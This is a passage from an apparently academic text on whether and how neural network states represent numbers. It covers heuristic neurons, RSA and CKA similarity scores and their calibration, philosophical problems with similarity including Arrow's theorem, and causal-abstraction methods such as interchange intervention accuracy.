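The neurons described so far are perfectly reliable, but a real one needs an overlap of only 0.6 to be labelled. Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests for what an internal feature represents, using a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is *sensitive*, because it responds to the bridge in many languages and in pictures. It is *specific*, because its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. It also has a *causal role*, because when researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was itself the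 bridge.

The overlap score combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. Because the two sets of prompts it compares are the same size, a score of 0.6 means that 60% of the prompts that fit the heuristic activate the neuron strongly, and 60% of the prompts that activate it strongly fit the heuristic. A neuron that barely passes is therefore a poor indicator on the usual definition, which requires near certainty.

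A neuron that only partly matches a range of results can still provide useful evidence. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 prompts have results from 150 to 180, and that 60 of a neuron's 100 strongest activations occur on those prompts. When the neuron is strongly active, the chance that the result is in the range rises from 10% to 60%. If a second neuron is just as reliable and its errors are independent of the first's, strong activity in both raises the chance to 95%, and a third such neuron raises it to 99.6%. Real neurons probably share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Combining evidence in this way would still help explain why Du and colleagues could read digits reliably from a group of neurons that mostly had no digit label.

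We cannot tell from the overlap score whether a neuron that fires for a result of 190 is wrong. It is wrong if it represents "150 to 180", but it can never be wrong if it represents whatever set of results makes it fire. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also arises for the frog's cell and the pellets.

Beckmann and Queloz report one possible answer, that training gives internal states functions by selecting them for their effects. A state is then in error when it is active outside its function. For a single heuristic, this probably leaves the content imprecise. A neuron that wrongly raises the score of 190 does little harm if the other neurons still produce the right answer, so training does little to correct it. The history of selection may support "roughly 150 to 180" without settling whether that range includes 149 or 183.

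Single neurons may also not be the right units. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. Beckmann and Queloz note that one neuron may contribute to dozens or hundreds of features. The 40% of activations that don't fit a label could then reflect other features the neuron contributes to, in which case they wouldn't be mistakes.

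### From local contents to a number

If groups of neurons do represent ranges and last digits, "between 150 and 160" and "ends in 8" together identify 158 only if they describe the same number. Being active at the same token doesn't ensure this, because neurons at the equals sign also respond to the operands. Direct heuristics are more plausibly about the same number, because their contributions are combined in one list of scores for the possible answers.

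Even so, the content of the whole can't simply be the conjunction of the local contents. Imagine that four heuristics are active for 36 + 59. One favours 80 to 89, one 90 to 99, one numbers ending in 5, and one numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No number fits all four, so their conjunction is a contradiction. Yet 95 fits three of them and every other number fits at most two, so the network gives the right answer. If the whole has a content, it is closer to "95 has the most support". (This is a case that Coniglio and colleagues' "contradictory" would suit, since the two ranges exclude each other.)

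Beckmann and Queloz think language models typically work this way. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to compact general procedures. One of their examples is addition, which combines several remainder mechanisms with estimates of size. They compare a model's output to the verdict of "a gigantic committee of drastically varying expertise".

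A model can also give a wrong answer even when one of its mechanisms is correct, because other mechanisms in the mixture can override it. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of logical inference in which researchers found a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms, which responded to the plausibility of the premises, often overrode it, and the models became less likely to accept valid arguments with implausible premises, such as that apples are "vegetations". Beckmann and Queloz think such cases make it harder to say that a model understands. They grant that people use shortcuts too, but say that people can also override them in favour of a few unifying principles.

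A network can follow one principle even if it has many imprecise parts. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It adds by rotating around circles, as in the Clock algorithm. One slow circle is too imprecise to select the answer, since 12 and 14 score 0.998 when 13 scores 1. The network combines five circles that turn at different speeds, and only 13 scores highly on all of them. Each circle preserves addition modulo 113 exactly, and the imprecision arises only in choosing an answer. The circles therefore all carry out the same operation, whereas a range heuristic and a units-digit heuristic preserve different things, and the range heuristic doesn't preserve addition at all.

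Whether the network represents the number 158 depends largely on whether the local results combine before the output. In a pure bag of heuristics, the neurons' contributions combine only as scores for numerals, so there is no shared state for the number 158 that later processing could use. The best candidate for something with the content 158 is then the high score of the numeral "158".

Some models seem to have more than this. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary of how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism represents the sum as ending in 95. Only 95 and 195 fit among the possible sums of two numbers below 100, so this comes close to a state for the number itself. The 13 directions in Gemma4-12B are a stronger case, because they carry the whole result before the model starts writing. In that model, a state that later processing uses can have number content, even if the neurons that produced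 it represent only ranges and remainders.

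## Scoring the similarity between activation geometry and the numbers

Geometric scores treat each activation as a point in space and measure how well the arrangement of the points matches the arrangement of the numbers. A perfect match scores 1. Unlike exact and partial maps, these scores can record a near miss. If the state for 57 lies slightly too close to the state for 58, then under a map the relation between them can only hold, fail or be left open.

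### Computing a score

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced one such score to neuroscience. To compare a brain with a computer model directly, researchers would have to know which neuron corresponds to which unit of the model. The review *Representational geometry* explains that representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing the distances among activity patterns in the brain with those in the model.

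To apply RSA to number states, we run a network on numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and store its activation $x_i$ for each, at one layer and position. We then compute the distance $\delta(x_i, x_j)$ between every two activations and choose a distance $d(a_i, a_j)$ between the numbers themselves, such as the absolute difference. The score is the correlation between these two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho_S\big(\delta(x_i,x_j),\; d(a_i,a_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

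Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order and -1 if the orders are opposite.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, works with positions instead. Let $X$ have one row of activations per number, and let $Y$ have one row of coordinates per number, which for a number line is just the number itself. After shifting every column so that it averages zero, the simplest version is

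$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $X$ and $Y$ have one column each, this is the square of the ordinary correlation between them.

Suppose that an invented network's states for 10, 11, 20 and 21 lie at the corners of a rectangle. The tens digit determines the horizontal position and the units digit the vertical one, and the rectangle is 2 wide and 1 high. The table gives the distances between the states and four candidate distances between the numbers, followed by the resulting scores. (For CKA, each column needs positions: the number, its logarithm, its last digit, and its two digits as separate coordinates.)

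| Pair | Between states | Absolute difference | Difference of logarithms | Difference modulo 10 | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 21 | 2.24 | 11 | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
| 11, 20 | 2.24 | 9 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| 11, 21 | 2 | 10 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| 20, 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA | | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.87 |
| CKA | | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

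The score for one set of states ranges from 0 to 0.96. The digits are the best-fitting description under RSA, while the number line fits best under CKA because the direction with the most spread, here the tens digit, dominates the calculation.

The scores also depend on the scale of each direction in activation space, which may make no difference to the network's output. If we stretch the rectangle vertically until it is 4 high, RSA for absolute difference falls from 0.74 to 0, and CKA falls from 0.96 to 0.25. But if we also divide the next layer's weights for that direction by four, the network's output is the same as before the stretch.

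Kornblith and colleagues make this point about stretches in general, but they still prefer a score that is sensitive to them. They prove that a score unaffected by any such change can't distinguish between any two representations with at least as many independent dimensions as examples. They also find that the directions with the most spread tend to be similar across separately trained networks. These are good reasons to use such a score to compare networks, but for assigning content, the scores don't show whether later processing uses the geometry.

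### Which distance between numbers

Anyone scoring similarity has to decide which items count as close. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, which used RSA on brain recordings, ranked differences in contrast along a line but differences in orientation around a circle. Orientation repeats every 180 degrees, so a bar tilted at 22.5 degrees is as close to one at 157.5 degrees as to one at 67.5. The choice is less clear for numbers, which could go on a line by size or on a circle by last digit.

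Addition preserves some distances between numbers but not others. If we add 100 to both 10 and 20, the absolute difference stays at 10 and the difference modulo 10 stays at 0, but the logarithmic difference shrinks from 0.69 to 0.09. Multiplication preserves the logarithmic difference. Neither operation preserves the number of shared digits. For example, 18 and 19 share one digit, but adding 1 to each gives 19 and 20, which share none.

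The distances that best describe language models are not the ones that addition favours. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8b, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the edit distance, which is the smallest number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. For 100 and 200 it is 1. The other was a psychological measure based on logarithms,

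$$d_{\log}(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|},$$

with a tiny constant added to each number so that it also works for 0. For positive numbers, this is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, and so are 10 and 20.

The two distances together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings, averaged over the models. The logarithmic distance alone explained 61%, and the edit distance alone explained 21%. These add up to more than 73% because numbers of similar size often share digits. When the researchers replaced the logarithmic distance with absolute difference, the combined figure fell to 57%.

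The mixture changed with the prompt and the notation. Writing each number inside "str()", which marks text in Python, raised the share that edit distance explained alone to 31%, while "int()", which marks an integer, lowered it to 16%. For numbers written in base 10, logarithmic distance explained 78% of Llama-3.1-70b's ratings and edit distance explained 11%. In base 4, logarithmic distance explained 34% and edit distance 37%.

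To study the model's activations as well as its ratings, Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8b's activations just before it gave its rating. Each probe estimates a distance as a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a constant. Estimates from the probe trained on logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Estimates from the probe trained on edit distance correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance. Each probe's estimates thus correlated with the other distance too, and the researchers take this to mean that the two kinds of similarity are entangled inside the model. Some of that correlation would appear even without entanglement, because the two distances are themselves correlated.

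The mixture can also lead to bad decisions. In one problem, the target was a compound at 785 parts per million, and the models had to choose the more similar of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8b chose wrongly in 37% of such problems, and in 47% of those with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did (0.02% and 0.41%).

This is some evidence that the states represent numerals, but it comes from prompts about similarity. Marjieh and colleagues mention earlier work in which models encoded the value of numbers linearly while solving addition problems. The same model may therefore score differently against the number line when it adds numbers than when it judges their similarity.

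### Scores that are high by chance

Even two unrelated sets of activations can get a high CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to two properties of networks that tend to grow together. One is width, the number of values in each activation. For two unrelated representations with $d$ random values for each of $n$ items, the expected score is about

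$$\frac{d}{d+n-1}.$$

Llama-3.1-8b's activations have 4,096 values, so two unrelated networks of this width would score about 0.98 on the numbers from 0 to 99. A high score by chance is much less likely when activations are compared with the number line, because it has only one dimension. By the same kind of calculation, random activations would score about 0.10 against it.

The other property is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers should match, so they often compare all of them and report the best score, which rises with the number of comparisons even if the networks have nothing in common. In an example on Gröger and colleagues' project page with two unrelated networks and 128 items, width alone brings the score to 0.67, and choosing the best layers raises it to 0.83.

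Their remedy is to shuffle which item goes with which, repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of layers, and do this many times. The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is then

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.8 becomes a calibrated score of 0.78 if the threshold is 0.1, 0.33 if it is 0.7, and 0 if it is 0.85. In the rectangle example, there are 24 ways to match the four states with the four numbers, and 8 of them give an RSA score of 0.74 for absolute difference. The calibrated score is therefore 0, and only a test with more numbers could raise it.

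Calibration also answers part of Newman's objection. Newman could choose a relation to suit any matching, but here the researcher fixes both distance measures in advance, and most shuffled matchings of a hundred numbers will score badly. A score well above the threshold therefore shows a correspondence that not every collection of the right size would have.

Gröger and colleagues used calibration to re-examine the "Platonic" hypothesis that models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model, on 1,024 images with text. Calibration reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the ability of its language model from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score that only counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models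 converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances or the global arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison varied two things at once, since the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances, which joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that both models share. After calibration, this score ranked the 204 pairs almost exactly as the neighbour score did (a rank correlation of 0.97). Requiring the distances to agree as well reduced the two scores to 39% and 35% of their original values at a moderate setting, and to below 6% at a stricter one. On this evidence, models agree on which items are related, both locally and globally, but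 much less on how far apart they are.

These experiments didn't involve arithmetic, but the distinction applies to number states. The shortest set of links joining the integers from 0 to 99 is the chain 0-1-2-...-99. States along a winding curve could preserve every link while badly distorting the distance from 0 to 99. A helix with a very wide period-10 circle would break the chain, because 7 would be closer to 17 than to 8.

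Calibration doesn't correct for the choice of items. For instance, GPT-J's number code breaks at 100, so a test on 0 to 99 would miss this.

### Counting features instead of distances

Even a well-calibrated score covers only one respect in which a network may resemble arithmetic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that questions about overall similarity have no stable answer. As Morreau (2010) reports in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, Goodman objected that anyone judging similarity must select the relevant properties and weight them by importance, and their importance changes with the context.

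The psychologist Amos Tversky made the weights explicit in 1977. On Tversky's account, similarity increases with the features that two things share and decreases with the features that only one of them has. Michael Weisberg's *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) adapted this to scientific models, in a form whose maximum is 1. In simplified form, if $N$ is the set of sums as the network gives them and $A$ the set of true sums,

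$$S = \frac{f(N\cap A)}{f(N\cap A)+\alpha f(N-A)+\beta f(A-N)}.$$

The function $f$ measures the importance of a set of features, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much an invented feature and a missing one lower the score. The example adder shares 9,600 sums with arithmetic, adds 400 false ones and lacks 400 true ones. If every sum counts equally, it scores 0.92 with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and 0.96 with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. If the 400 problems it gets wrong are each ten times as important as the others, it scores 0.55 with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

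On Weisberg's account, the scientist's purposes determine the weights. That is sensible for judging a model of a harbour, but it would again make a network's content depend on the interests of the people studying it.

In *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, Blumson (2018) shows that counting features and measuring distances are logically independent. Distance is the same in both directions, but the number of properties that one thing has and another lacks can depend on which thing we start from. A green, round, yucky pea differs from a brown, round, tasteless chickpea by two properties (green and yucky), while the chickpea differs from the pea by one (brown), if being tasteless counts as lacking a property. Distances between different things must also be greater than zero. Difference modulo 10 fails this condition unless we treat numbers such as 7 and 17, which are zero apart, as a single point.

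Counting shared features runs into a version of Newman's problem. If every set defines a property, the numbers 10, 11, 20 and 21 have 16 properties among them, and any two of the numbers share exactly four, so all the pairs are equally similar. Blumson therefore counts only "sparse" properties, the ones that make things really resemble each other. For a network, the heuristic neurons might determine which properties count. "Ends in 8" would count because some neurons respond to it, and being in the set {3, 88, 141} would count only if the network treated those numbers alike.

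### Why respects of similarity may not combine

Morreau argues that the difficulty goes deeper than choosing weights, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Each respect of similarity plays the part of a voter, and the overall comparison plays the part of the election result. Applied to networks that we want to rank by their likeness to addition, the conditions are:

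- The overall ranking compares every two networks and is transitive, so if A is at least as similar to addition as B, and B as C, then A is at least as similar as C.
- How two networks compare overall depends only on how those two compare in the particular respects.
- A network that is at least as similar as another in every respect is at least as similar overall.
- There is no "dictator", a respect such that being more similar in it always guarantees being at least as similar overall.

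No method satisfies all these conditions if there are at least three networks and the rankings in the separate respects can occur in any combination. Suppose we rank three networks separately by share of exact answers, average error and RSA score.

| Respect | Most similar | Next | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | A | B | C |
| Average error | B | C | A |
| RSA | C | A | B |

A beats B in two respects out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so majority rule can't rank them. We could order the respects by importance and use the later ones only to break ties, but then the top respect would decide every comparison in which it wasn't tied. If exact answers came first, a network with slightly more of them would always win, however large its errors.

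According to Morreau, we need a rate of exchange, so that a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another. Morreau doubts that there usually is one, and borrows an example from John Maynard Keynes. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles a blue morocco one in its leather and a red calf one in its colour, but there may be no fact about which resemblance is greater. It is just as hard to say how much extra average error one more percentage point of exact answers would justify.

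Measuring how much more similar one network is than another doesn't help if each scale has an arbitrary unit and zero point, because the measurements for any two networks then carry no more information than their order. Morreau says the assumption that units and zero points are arbitrary is important, and it looks doubtful for arithmetic, where a share of correct answers has a natural zero. If every respect had positive scores with a true zero, we could multiply each network's scores together. Changing the unit of one score would multiply every network's product by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same, and no respect would be a dictator. But we could equally well square one of the scores first, which would give it more weight and might change the ranking. Multiplying scores therefore escapes the theorem but doesn't resolve Goodman's complaint about weights.

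Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, independently discovered the same application of the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They accept that mere orderings can't be combined, and propose representing each respect with a "ranking function", which assigns numerical degrees. They also think ordinary vagueness explains the apparent lack of exchange rates. Morreau had considered this explanation and replied that a vague rate should at least let us say whether "only a little" or "quite a lot" of one thing makes up for another, and often we can't.

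Kroedel and Huber also examine the assumption that any combination of rankings can occur, which fails if one respect depends on another. In arithmetic, for example, a network with no wrong answers must also have zero average error. They don't think such dependence avoids the theorem in general, because the theorem still applies if some group of respects is independent.

To belong to the network, the missing rate of exchange would have to come from how strongly later processing responds to each direction in activation space. Morreau grants that directions in space do trade off, since a step north can make up for a step east, but distance alone doesn't fix the network's rate. In the original rectangle, a change of one in the tens digit moves the state twice as far as a change of one in the units digit, and the next layer's weights could reverse that ratio.

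### What a score of 0.8 leaves open

Suppose the states for 0 to 99 have an RSA score of 0.8 with absolute difference, and calibration barely lowers it. The arrangement of the states is then clearly related to the size of the numbers, but other descriptions may fit too. A distance uncorrelated with absolute difference could still score up to 0.6 on the same states, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and a correlated one could score higher. For 10, 11, 20 and 21, absolute and logarithmic difference correlate at 0.97, so a score of 0.8 for one would allow anything from about 0.63 to 0.92 for the other. Testing the competing descriptions on numbers that separate them, such as 785, 685 and 791, is more informative than a high score for one of them.

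A perfect score would also not determine which number each state represents. All the absolute differences stay the same if we take the state for each number $n$ to stand for $99-n$ instead, but true sums become false. For example, 40 + 17 = 57 becomes 59 + 82 = 42.

A CKA score of 0.8 does not mean that the states are 80% accurate. If the example adder's states lie evenly along a line, comparing the state it reaches after each of the 10,000 sums with the true answer gives a score of 0.998. A network that rounds both operands down to a multiple of ten before adding them scores 0.990, although it gets only 1% of the sums right. Rounding changes the answer by at most 18, which has little effect on a score computed over sums from 0 to 198.

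The score also pools all the states, so it can't identify the one after 28 + 39 as wrong. To count as wrong, that state must have 57 as its content and 67 as its target, and a correlation doesn't assign it either one.

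## Scoring how closely the computation follows an arithmetic procedure

Unlike a correlation, an experiment on the network can assign a number to the state after 28 + 39. If we copy that state from the example adder into a longer sum, just before the network adds 1, the answer is 58. The state therefore has the same effect on later processing as the state for 57. The method of causal abstraction combines many such experiments into a score for a whole procedure.

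### Swapping part of a sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in three steps. Researchers first write the proposed procedure as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. They then align each variable with some part of the network's activations. Finally, they replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. The paper calls this replacement an interchange intervention, and it is a form of activation patching.

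Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One possible procedure first computes $P = x + y$ and then outputs $P + z$. To test whether the network follows this procedure, we run it on a "source" input, 5 + 4 + 9, and copy the part of the activations that we think carries $P$ into a run on a "base" input, 4 + 2 + 5. Under the procedure, $P$ is now 9, from the source, and $z$ is still 5, from the base, so the predicted answer is 14. Other hypotheses about the swapped part predict other answers.

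| What the swapped part carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 11 |
| $x$ | 12 |
| $y$ | 13 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 14 |
| $z$ | 15 |
| $x$ and $z$ | 16 |
| $y$ and $z$ | 17 |
| All three | 18 |

Most swaps are less informative than this one. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the partial sum from 4 + 5 + 6 replaces the one in 1 + 2 + 3. The predicted output is 12 whichever two numbers are added first, so this swap can't show which pair the network adds first. Researchers therefore need many swaps.

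An answer of 14 also doesn't show that the network has already added $x$ and $y$, because the answer would be the same if the swapped part held 5 and 4 separately. The evidence for addition has to come from finding a layer where swapping $x$ alone no longer works but swapping the pair still does.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$,

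$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\big],$$

where $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's answer after the swap, $A_{s\to b}$ is the procedure's answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Some swaps succeed even if the chosen part does nothing, because the variable has the same value in both inputs. With numbers from 1 to 10, this happens in 10% of pairs for $x$ and 6.7% for $x + y$. On yes-or-no tasks it can happen about half the time, so the same score means less there.

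The part that carries $x + y$ is unlikely to be a tidy group of neurons. Researchers therefore often swap the activation's values along $k$ directions instead:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R^{\top}R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, and the rows of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. Distributed alignment search finds these vectors by adjusting $R$ until the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. The alignment is a large part of the hypothesis. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

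### Three numbers in GPT-2 small

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this method to GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model. They trained it further on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 until it solved the task perfectly. There are only 1,000 such sums, so they could test every pair.

They compared seven procedures, each with one intermediate variable: a single number ($x$, $y$ or $z$), the sum of two ($x+y$, $y+z$ or $x+z$), or the full sum. For each procedure and layer, they searched for 64, 128 or 256 directions in the activations of all the tokens together. The number of directions made little difference.

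Up to layer 4, researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately, so GPT-2 had apparently not added any of them yet. At layer 11, they could swap only the full sum. The layers in between fitted several procedures imperfectly. Of the three partial sums, $x+y$ fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so $x$ is available when it processes $y$ but $z$ is not.

The full sum scored perfectly at every layer, even where the three numbers were still separate. Moving everything relevant from one input to another also moves the answer, whether or not any addition has taken place. Pîslar and colleagues call this procedure "trivial" because it always fits but gives no information about the intermediate steps.

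### What a 70% success rate means

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a procedure that passes 70% of its swaps is a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one.

An IIA of 70% is compatible with very different patterns of success. If swaps succeed exactly when both inputs belong to a certain set, that set contains about 84% of the inputs, since $0.84^2 \approx 0.7$, and the procedure fits perfectly within it. If each swap instead has an independent 70% chance of success, the largest set in which every swap works would contain only about 15 inputs out of 1,000.

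Before Pîslar and colleagues' work, researchers handled partial success by looking for this largest set. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Using 1,000 examples, they ran about a million swaps for each variable and location. They linked two examples if the swap worked in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. For almost all the variables they tested, the procedure fitted BERT perfectly on a substantial group. The groups were much smaller for an older type of network that did badly at the task.

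Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because one failed swap is enough to keep an input out of the group. If we swap the first operand in the example adder, the answer is wrong only when the source's first operand and the base's second operand both end in 8 or 9, so IIA is 96%. But the largest set with no failures contains only 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs, for example all those whose first operand doesn't end in 8 or 9. That set leaves out 1,600 pairs that the adder gets right.

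### Different procedures for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues' solution is to assign different inputs to different procedures. In one of their illustrations, the network computes $x+y$ first if $x$ is at most 3, computes $y+z$ first if $x$ is from 4 to 6, and follows the trivial procedure if $x$ is larger. They define the strength of such a combination as

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial procedure}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

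The illustration has a strength of 60%, because $x$ is at most 6 in 600 of the 1,000 sums. "Faithfulness" here means IIA, which is a different measure from the faithfulness used for circuits. Assigning every input to the trivial procedure gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If every input is assigned to $x+y$ instead, strength is full and faithfulness equals that procedure's IIA.

To find the best combination at a given level of faithfulness, they score each pair of inputs under each procedure: 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. For each procedure, they build a set of inputs, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often, and stop before the average score falls below the chosen level. They assign the largest set to its procedure, then repeat with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the trivial procedure.

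At layer 7, combinations of procedures were stronger than single procedures when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1. Combining $x+y$ with $x$ or $y$ helped, as did combining $y+z$ or $x+z$ with $z$, and combining all the procedures helped most. At 0.8, combinations no longer had an advantage.

They repeated the experiment with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". At perfect faithfulness, the single procedures covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. The set is very small, and 88% of it is 56 expressions. Swaps can also succeed by chance more easily here because the answers are only true or false.

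### When any procedure fits

All these scores depend on how freely researchers may choose the alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task can achieve perfect IIA on any network that performs the task.

The proof relies on a few fairly mild assumptions. Every input must produce a different activation at each layer, so no information is lost, and each layer must have some activation that produces each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables. An alignment can then be any reversible function, applied to the activations before the swap and undone afterwards. Roughly, a swap creates a combination that no single input produces, so the function can turn it into whatever activation gives the predicted answer. The result resembles Newman's.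 If any mapping is allowed, a match shows little more than that the network is big enough.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They used flexible neural networks as alignments and tested Pythia language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm reached an IIA of 100% even in untrained models with random weights. However, the alignment did badly when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training.

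This creates the dilemma in the title. Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear alignments, such as swaps along fixed directions, but may then miss anything that a network encodes in a more complicated way. If they allow more complicated alignments, they have no principled place to stop. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear alignments where there is reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise examining how accuracy rises with the complexity of the alignment. They also think success on unseen inputs should play a crucial role.

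The linear restriction is less limiting for arithmetic than it may seem, because it doesn't require the numbers to lie on a line. The helix in GPT-J is curved, but it occupies only nine directions, so swapping the values along them transfers the whole encoding of a number.

### Control and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but consider it a limited problem. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment exists, however strange, because the alignment gives real control over the network's output. But they don't think every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and an alignment that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to help us predict this.

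They are also somewhat reassured that strange alignments are hard to find, and write that even reversible neural networks could not learn them. This claim is too strong, because in Sutter and colleagues' experiments on judging whether pairs of objects match, reversible networks learned nearly perfect alignments for two of the three algorithms.

The appeal to new inputs is more convincing. If a child solves a matching task with shapes and faces by judging sameness, we would expect the same method to work with arrows. Some of the evidence from arithmetic passes a similar test. Feucht and colleagues used ordinary sums to find circles in Llama-3.1-8B, then used those circles to change the model's answers about months and weekdays. An alignment that worked only because it was flexible would probably not have transferred.

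When a network follows an algorithm almost perfectly, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it natural to say that it misrepresents its input when it departs from the algorithm. This gives the simple algorithm priority over a rival that includes the exceptions, such as the example adder's actual rule, even though the rival would have an IIA of 100%. They suggest that the simple algorithm may have this priority because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the departures as errors and tends to correct them.

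### False positives with linear alignments

Linear alignments can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two-digit addition in Llama3.1-8B. The proposed procedure has a variable for whether the units digits produce a carry. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so replacing the first problem's carry value with the second's should change 91 to 81.

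Using a slightly more flexible alignment than a rotation, they got the predicted answer in almost all cases at layer 20. A swap of this kind has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w.$$

The swap measures the difference between the two activations along one direction, $r$, and then moves the base activation along another, $w$. If $r$ separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along $w$ changes the answer by 10, the swap can succeed even if the model never uses $r$ to control $w$, because the alignment itself connects them.

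Two checks suggest that this is what happened. When the researchers removed the two dimensions the alignment had found, accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They then fitted the same kind of alignment to absurd procedures in which the carry changes the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9. All of these reached at least 96.6%.

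The removal test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The results also don't rule out that Llama has a carry variable in a more complicated form. In Qwen3-4B, for example, Wen and colleagues found signs of a continuous estimate of the carry, which a yes-or-no variable would describe badly.

A plain rotation, in which $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, could not align the carry variable, so a stricter limit would have prevented this false positive. However, the researchers prove that rotations can produce such features under narrower conditions. A single direction halfway between $r$ and $w$ partly measures $r$ and partly moves along $w$.

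Pîslar and colleagues used rotations, and their method failed to find any partial sum at layer 11, so it can't fit everything. But they allowed up to 256 directions, which leaves more room for accidental connections than a single direction does. Two useful checks would be to fit the same number of directions to a procedure that nobody believes the model follows, and to test whether removing the directions for $x+y$ makes the model's sums less accurate.

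### What swaps add to geometric scores

Unlike RSA and CKA, swaps test whether later computation depends on the states. In the 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues trained classifiers that could read one of the variables from the activations at nearly every location they examined, but swaps succeeded at only a few of these locations.

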